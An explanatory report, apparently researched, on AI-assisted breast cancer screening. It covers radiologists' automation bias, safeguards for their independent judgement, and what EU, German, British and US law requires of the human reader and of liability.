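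Any loss of skill would take longer to appear than these experiments lasted. AJMC notes that AI's influence on screening may change over time, which MASAI's single round could not show. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of trainees, gives some grounds for concern. Trainees who changed a rating after seeing the AI result did so for various reasons, including that it had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted AI more than their own first judgement. A trainee could therefore become more confident without becoming better at reading.

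A service could check whether its readers can still manage without AI by having them read a set of mammograms unaided every year, starting before it introduces the software. Readers who have lost that ability would check the software poorly and could not replace it during a breakdown, which is one reason women gave for keeping skilled readers.

### Distrusting a right result

Radiologists in real screening have also been reluctant to trust the software. In Stockholm's ScreenTrustCAD trial, a mammogram went to a consensus discussion if either radiologist or the software flagged it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the outcomes of these flags among 54,991 women. The last column is the product of the two before it.

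| Flagged by | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| Both radiologists, not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panels recalled women a third as often when only AI had flagged them as when one radiologist had, but recalls after an AI flag were six times as likely to reveal cancer. The researchers, led by Karin Dembrower, suspect that the panels undervalued the software and may have missed cancers as a result.

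The 22% doesn't prove it, because a panel that recalls only the most convincing flags will find cancer in a high share of them, and the flags it dismissed were presumably weaker. As the researchers acknowledge, the signs of cancer may also have been less obvious to a human eye. The last column is better evidence, since even with so few recalls, an AI flag led to a cancer diagnosis twice as often as a flag from one radiologist. Interval cancers among the dismissed flags will show how many the panels got wrong.

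Older detection software raised similar doubts. Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2020), in *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI*, describe British readers who had to work out for themselves why a program had marked something. One dismissed a whole row of marks as "all on innocent things". Such explanations could be right, but they could also be unreliable, because the program gave no reasons to check them against.

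Readers who use the software's marks can become more accurate. RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* reports that AI support improved overall accuracy in a Dutch-led study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. Sensitivity was 81.7% without AI and 87.2% with it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), although chance could explain the difference. *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* describes eye tracking which showed that readers with AI spent longer on the regions containing lesions and looked at less of the breast overall. Searching a smaller area helps when the software has marked the cancer. In the British experiment, the software often had not marked it, and readers with AI missed more cancers after searching less.

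### Comparing the safeguards

Programmes have several ways to protect a reader's judgement, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Safeguard | Tests so far | Extra human work |
|---|---|---|
| A first reading before the AI result appears | Compared with showing AI first, in a laboratory | Little |
| One of two readers blinded to AI | ScreenTrustCAD blinded both, with no comparison group that saw AI | A full second reading |
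| AI shown only at arbitration | Used in screening in ScreenTrustCAD | The additional cases discussed |
| Planted test cases | Tried in a simulated search task | The planted readings |
| Audit of cleared examinations | AITIC's parallel double reading checked them all | Depends on the sample |

The most natural-sounding safeguard, having radiologists read the mammogram before they see the AI result, did little in the experiment that tested it. Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, half of them malignant, and secretly moved 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 readings when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they abandoned a correct opinion for it in 61 of 180. The study was too small to exclude a moderate benefit from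 reading first.

Pesapane still recommends that radiologists read the mammogram and write down their opinion before seeing the AI result. The written record also lets a screening service see how often AI changed a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. PRAIM's safety net followed this order, but MASAI held back only the AI's marks and let radiologists see its score before they read.

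Wrong decisions in the Milan experiment halved, to 32 and 31 of 180, when radiologists also saw heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the software. But they saw the heatmaps in the last of three sessions, after reading the mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Pesapane himself warns that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

Blinding goes further by keeping the AI result from the reader. When de Vries and colleagues surveyed British readers in 2020, 54% thought the specialist should be blinded to the AI opinion, yet 52% thought first readers should have access to it and 51% thought second readers should. Existing practice doesn't settle the question either, because it also varies. Procter and colleagues call British double reading "(semi-)independent" and observed second readers working with the first reader's comments on the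 form.

In a routing programme, blinding one reader to the AI result would add no readings for the highest-scoring tenth of mammograms, because two people read those anyway. Blinding is harder for the rest. If the single-reading list contains only low-scoring mammograms, the reader can infer that each score is low, so the programme would have to mix them with others. A blinded reader would also not see the AI's marks, which probably account for much of the extra detection in MASAI.

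Showing AI only at arbitration keeps the first readings independent and still uses what the software finds. Sixty-eight per cent of the British readers wanted the third reader or panel to see the AI opinion. In Stockholm and in GEMINI, however, panels seldom acted on AI flags. Arbitration also can't help when both first readings miss the cancer.

Planted cases are meant to counter the rarity of cancer by giving readers more to find. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a test of this idea in a task designed to resemble screening. Participants found more targets, but in the second experiment false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, so they were no better at telling targets from normal images. Planting cases to measure readers' performance, as Evans and colleagues did, looks more useful. To test for automation bias, though, a service would have to plant real cancers that its software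 had scored low, and it may have few of those.

An audit can show when a reader has lost independence, but can't restore it. The auditor must read without the AI score, or the same bias will affect both readings. In AITIC, nearly 20,000 cleared mammograms included only 11 cancers, so an audit must cover many mammograms to find even a few cancers. Clauser recommends regularly testing the software on a separate set of local mammograms. This test doesn't depend on anyone staying alert, and a set with many cancers is an advantage because software, unlike a human reader, doesn't become more likely to flag a mammogram when cancer is common.

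### One radiologist with AI in place of two

Two checks are independent if the second is no more likely to miss a cancer that the first missed than one the first found. Software and radiologists are not independent in this sense, even when neither sees the other's result. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 70% of examinations that the software scored lowest contained 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found (107 of 5,977), but 34.5% of those that appeared later as interval cancers (625 of 1,812).

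Readers missed 23% of all these cancers, and the software would have cleared 9%. If the readers' errors and the software's were unrelated, both would have missed the same cancer in 23% of 9% of cases, or about 170, but this happened in 625.

Not all 625 were mistakes. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers, 19 of which had low AI scores. When radiologists reviewed those 19 in retrospect, they saw no sign of cancer in 12. The other seven had at least a faint sign that both the original readers and the software had missed.

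AI software flags some of the cancers that two radiologists miss, but fewer than half in two British studies of different products. It flagged 41.2% of interval cancers in *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* and 25.0% in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

Readers who see the AI result are more likely to miss the cancers that the AI missed. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers found 71% of those cancers without AI and 39% with it. Two unaided readers whose errors were unrelated would together find 92%, because the second would miss only 29% of the 29% that the first missed. Real readers' errors are related, as the French second readers showed, so a real pair would find somewhere between 71% and 92%.

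While the software works well, this effect leads to few missed cancers across a whole programme. If seeing a low score made radiologists miss the same proportion of low-scoring cancers as in that experiment, they would find about 48 fewer of the 107 in the Norwegian data, or half a cancer fewer per 10,000 women. In MASAI, routing found 14 more cancers per 10,000 women than double reading did. One radiologist with good software can therefore find as many cancers as two radiologists without it.

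The single radiologist is much less able to replace two readers as a check on the software. Suppose a new scanner lowers the scores, and ten of the 60 cancers a programme would normally find move into the low-risk group. At the rates in the British experiment, readers who ignored the scores would find seven of the ten, and readers who relied on the scores would find four. A programme that gives up its second reader needs to test the software regularly, because the remaining reader may not detect such a fault.

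## What do laws and professional rules require of the human reader?

The European Union's AI law requires people to oversee mammography software but does not require anyone to look at each mammogram. Where that duty exists, it comes from a country's screening rules or, in the United States, from a federal law on mammography. A programme could therefore comply with the AI law and still break national rules if no person read some of the mammograms.

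### Overseeing a system and reading an image

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Software that helps diagnose cancer generally counts as high-risk, because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Under Article 14, makers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse a result. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

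Neither article requires a person to check every result. Article 14 ties the amount of oversight to the risk, the context and how independently the system works. It requires individual checks only when software identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must then generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for medical images.

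The power to disregard a result is arguably worth little if nobody sees the images behind it. A rule-out programme would therefore need to give its overseers a practical way to use it, such as pulling out the mammograms of women who report a lump, reading a sample of cleared mammograms, or switching the software off when its scores shift. With such measures, the programme could plausibly satisfy Article 14. The Australian women who disagreed about triage had two ideas of human control, and the AI Act protects control over the system rather than a human decision on every mammogram.

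### When the oversight duty starts

Article 14 of the AI Act does not yet bind makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties for these products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Software already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the software is intended for public authorities, however, its makers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

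A Swedish region that runs its own screening would presumably count as a public authority, but a German screening unit led by contracted doctors might not, so the same product could face different deadlines in the two countries. A significant redesign after August 2028 would also bring a product under the Act immediately.

Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. This duty is weaker than the one that applied until July, when they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

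Medical devices could still be moved out of the main part of the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving them to another section of the Act's annex, and according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the Act would then apply to them only to a limited extent. The campaign group Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful obligations. Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to leave devices where they were, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. The July regulation moved only machinery.

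However, the Commission's proposal was part of a wider revision of device law that is still unfinished. Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. If devices did move, a duty of human oversight would apply to them mainly through new rules under device law.

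### Does data protection law give a right to a human reading?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to such a right. It lets people refuse a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. For health data, the only exceptions are when the person explicitly consents or a law authorises the decision for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation needs safeguards in both cases.

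Routing triage should fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR because a radiologist reads every mammogram. However, European data protection authorities consider a token check insufficient, and say the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A woman might similarly argue that the AI's score is an automated decision if the radiologist approves every low score.

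Radiologists can read a mammogram faster when software tags it as normal and still be willing to disagree with the software. In PRAIM, Eisemann and colleagues measured a median reading time of 16 seconds for mammograms tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag, but the radiologists still sent thousands of the tagged mammograms to a consensus conference.

Rule-out is harder to defend because software alone decides that a mammogram is normal. A normal result ends the programme's assessment of a woman until the next round, so if the software misses her cancer, she loses her chance of early treatment. That effect is surely significant, and she can't know in advance that it will happen to her. Supporters of rule-out could say that a normal result changes nothing for a woman without cancer, and that women can see a doctor if they notice a symptom. A cautious programme would still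 seek explicit consent or a national law that allows rule-out.

Requiring each woman's consent would reduce the saving, because some would decline. In the Norwegian survey, roughly half of respondents were willing to join a study of AI triage. If half consented, the programme in the earlier example would need 15,000 readings per 10,000 women instead of 10,000.

The United Kingdom has since rewritten its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rule covers decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". It relaxes the restrictions on many of these decisions but still tightly limits those that use health data.

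### How many people must read in each country?

Germany has the most explicit rule. The G-BA, the committee that decides what statutory health insurance covers, sets it out in a binding directive, *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026). Two doctors must read each screening mammogram in separate places or at separate times, without knowing each other's finding. If their findings differ, they settle the case with the unit's lead doctor, who is responsible for the final assessment and for sending it to the woman. The readers must also consider images from her previous screening.

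In the national programme, software cannot lawfully be either of the two readers, even if it is as good as a radiologist, because it is not a doctor. In PRAIM, two radiologists therefore read every mammogram the software tagged as normal, and Eisemann and colleagues could only calculate what would have happened without those readings.

The directive's definition of independence requires each doctor to be unaware of the other's finding, but it doesn't stop both from seeing the same AI result. In PRAIM, both readers used the AI viewer for 107,769 women. Those readings met the requirement, although one misleading tag could have influenced both doctors.

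German readers also have to prove their competence. They normally read the mammograms of at least 5,000 women a year, and every year they assess a set of test cases. A reader with serious shortcomings must repeat the test and loses the licence to read after failing again. Every six months the lead doctor tells readers how many false positives and false negatives they have had. A programme could use the existing annual test to check whether its doctors are losing the skill to read without AI.

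A draft revision would lower the starting age from 50 to 45 and still require two doctors, so the number of readings would grow. However, according to the German clinical guideline quoted in DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte*, AI has the potential to reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good. The guideline doesn't override the directive, though.

QuaMaDi, a German mammography programme separate from the national one, used to have a second, independent radiologist assess every mammogram. Since July 2025, AI has been allowed to do the second reading, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

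| Programme | People who read each mammogram | Role open to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, national screening | Two doctors | Advising either doctor |
| Germany, QuaMaDi | Two radiologists, or one with AI | Second reader |
| England | Two readers | Replacement and triage within a trial |
| Australia | Two readers | Under study in a trial |
| Stockholm, Capio S:t Göran | One radiologist | Second reader |
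| Denmark, Capital Region | One for low scores, two for the rest | Routing triage |
| United States | One physician | Aid, or reordering the list |

In all of these programmes, a human reads every screening mammogram. In late 2021, Denmark's Capital Region began using a single human reader for mammograms with low AI scores. Sweden's regions organise screening, and the Stockholm hospital openly replaced its second reader with AI, so Swedish rules evidently allow a single human reader.

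In England, national guidance still requires double reading. The Serbian news report *Britanski zdravstveni servis zvanično uvodi veštačku inteligenciju u dijagnostici raka dojke* (2026) describes a trial in which AI replaces one of two radiologists, although the headline presents it as the health service officially introducing AI. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that this trial, EDITH, will run for three years, so any change to the national rule before 2029 would be made without the trial's full results.

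BreastScreen Australia's accreditation standards have long required two independent readings, with a third to settle disagreements. Ireland's health service told The Irish Times (*AI being examined for use in State's breast cancer screening*, 2026) that it was "exploring" AI because of rising demand and a shortage of radiographers. Radiographers take the mammograms, so software that reads them would do little to ease that shortage.

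The European Commission's breast cancer guidelines favour double reading over single reading, but they are advisory, so a country that switches to one reader with AI would not be breaking EU law.

### One physician in the United States

American law, like German law, clearly requires a person to read mammograms, but it requires less reading. The Mammography Quality Standards Act requires only one reading of each mammogram, but a qualified physician must do it and be named in the report. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years, about a tenth of the German minimum.

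The mammography rules require the interpreting physician to be named, and a mammogram that nobody has read doesn't have one. Rule-out would therefore need a change in those rules as well as permission to sell the software. The FDA is responsible for both, since it enforces the mammography law and regulates medical devices.

Software that only reorders the reading list fits the FDA's existing category for triage and notification. Software that removes cases from the list, known as a rule-out device, does not, so its maker would have to ask the FDA to create a new category or apply for full premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA had authorised no rule-out device for mammography by early 2025, and it is unclear whether it has authorised one since.

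Fan and colleagues propose a method that gives some idea of the evidence a maker might offer, though it is research and not FDA policy. They considered judging a rule-out device by how often its results prove right. If the software does better than guessing, a larger share of recalled women will have cancer, but the share of normal results that are correct could go up or down. Measuring that second share means finding out which women with normal results had cancer, which is difficult and expensive, so they preferred their score based on recalls and detected cancers.

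They applied the approach to an American simulation in which software removed 19.3% of mammograms. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%. With cancer in 0.7% of examinations, there would be about 700 fewer false alarms and three or four more missed cancers per 100,000 examinations. For America, they treat one missed cancer as being as bad as 162 false alarms, so the extra missed cancers offset about 570 of the false alarms avoided. This leaves a slight net benefit, but it was not statistically significant. A maker relying on such data would struggle to show that the software benefits women rather than only saving radiologists time.

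### Telling women, and letting them refuse

The AI Act does not give women a general right to know that software has read their mammogram. Its duty to inform people about high-risk AI and its right to an explanation of a decision apply to a separate list of uses, such as hiring and credit. That list includes triaging emergency patients, but not medical devices that sort mammograms.

The GDPR requires screening programmes to tell women how their data is used. If a decision is solely automated, programmes must also disclose that fact and give meaningful information about the logic behind it. A rule-out programme would therefore have to disclose more than one in which AI advises a radiologist.

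German women receive a decision aid with their invitation and can ask to talk to a doctor first. The aid has to explain how screening works, so one that describes two doctors' readings but omits the software would be hard to reconcile with that purpose. From 1 January 2027, women can also object to some processing of their data, such as the release of their images for outside quality checks, but this does not give them a right to refuse AI.

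Whether a woman can insist on a human reader depends on the workflow. She has a strong case under Article 22 of the GDPR if nobody would otherwise read her mammogram. If a radiologist reads it with AI, the woman has only the GDPR's general right to object to some uses of her data for reasons particular to her situation, and a programme can override her objection on compelling grounds. Opt-outs like the one in GEMINI go further. A programme that wants to keep women's trust can offer one even if no law requires it.

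American mammography rules entitle women to a plain-language summary of their results but don't require that they be told about AI. Some states add their own requirements. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell patients they are using it and to review the records the AI creates.

### Who answers for a cancer nobody looked for?

Suppose software gives a woman's mammogram a low score, nobody reads it, and a year later she finds a lump that proves to be cancer. To win compensation from the programme or a doctor, she would generally have to show that someone failed in their duty and that this harmed her.

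Harm may be harder for the patient to prove, because even experts looking back can't see most interval cancers on the earlier images. If her cancer wasn't visible, a radiologist would not have found it, and her claim would probably fail regardless of the rules on reading mammograms. Even if it was visible, she must still show that finding it a year earlier would have made a difference.

If software alone cleared a woman's mammogram and she was later found to have cancer, she could show a breach in Germany's national programme without arguing about the software's quality, because two doctors should have read the mammogram. The lead doctor, who is responsible for the final assessment, would be the obvious person to hold accountable. An American clinic would also break the rules by issuing a result without an interpreting physician. Once the clinic learned of her cancer, someone there would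 also have to review the earlier mammogram.

If national rules permitted rule-out, responsibility would shift to the people who set up the system, because a radiologist can't misread a mammogram she never received. The programme would have to justify its threshold, its monitoring and its handling of women with symptoms, and the clinician who approved the threshold might have to defend it. Lawyers in such a case would want the software's records, but the AI Act requires users to keep automatic logs for only six months unless other law sets a longer period. A programme should keep them at least until the next screening round, since interval cancers can appear at any time before then.

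The maker is less likely to be sued if the software performed as promised. One missed cancer does not prove a defect, because every product misses some cancers. The woman would have to show that she was entitled to expect better. She would have a stronger case if an update had made the software worse or the maker had hidden a known weakness.

A new EU Product Liability Directive, which expressly includes software, will soon make claims against makers easier. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while mammography software sold before then stays under the old rules. Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In the United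 States, full premarket approval shields a maker from many state-law claims, but clearance based on similarity to an older product generally doesn't.

A screening programme can also take on the manufacturer's duties by accident. The software in PRAIM is approved in Europe to help radiologists read mammograms. If a programme used the software's "normal" tags to skip that reading, it would change the product's intended purpose, and under EU device law whoever does that takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The programme could no longer rely on the manufacturer's approval, even though the software's scores would be the same.

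### Overruling the software

Radiologists who make the final decision also bear the legal risk of disagreeing with AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked American adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit over a missed brain bleed or lung cancer. About half sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the brain bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had caught it. The lung cancer case showed a similar pattern.

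These were short written cases, not real trials, and neither concerned mammography. But they suggest that rejecting a flag counts against a radiologist in hindsight, while a low score offers some defense. Needless recalls seldom lead to lawsuits, so a reader worried about liability has a reason to accept doubtful flags and little reason to look harder at mammograms the software has cleared. Any alert that PRAIM's radiologists rejected could be used against them if the woman later had cancer.

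The jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist if they also heard how often the AI raised false alarms. In GEMINI, for instance, dismissing a flag was nearly always right. If programmes recorded their software's false alarms and readers' reasons for rejecting flags, radiologists would have a fairer defence and could more easily use their own judgement.
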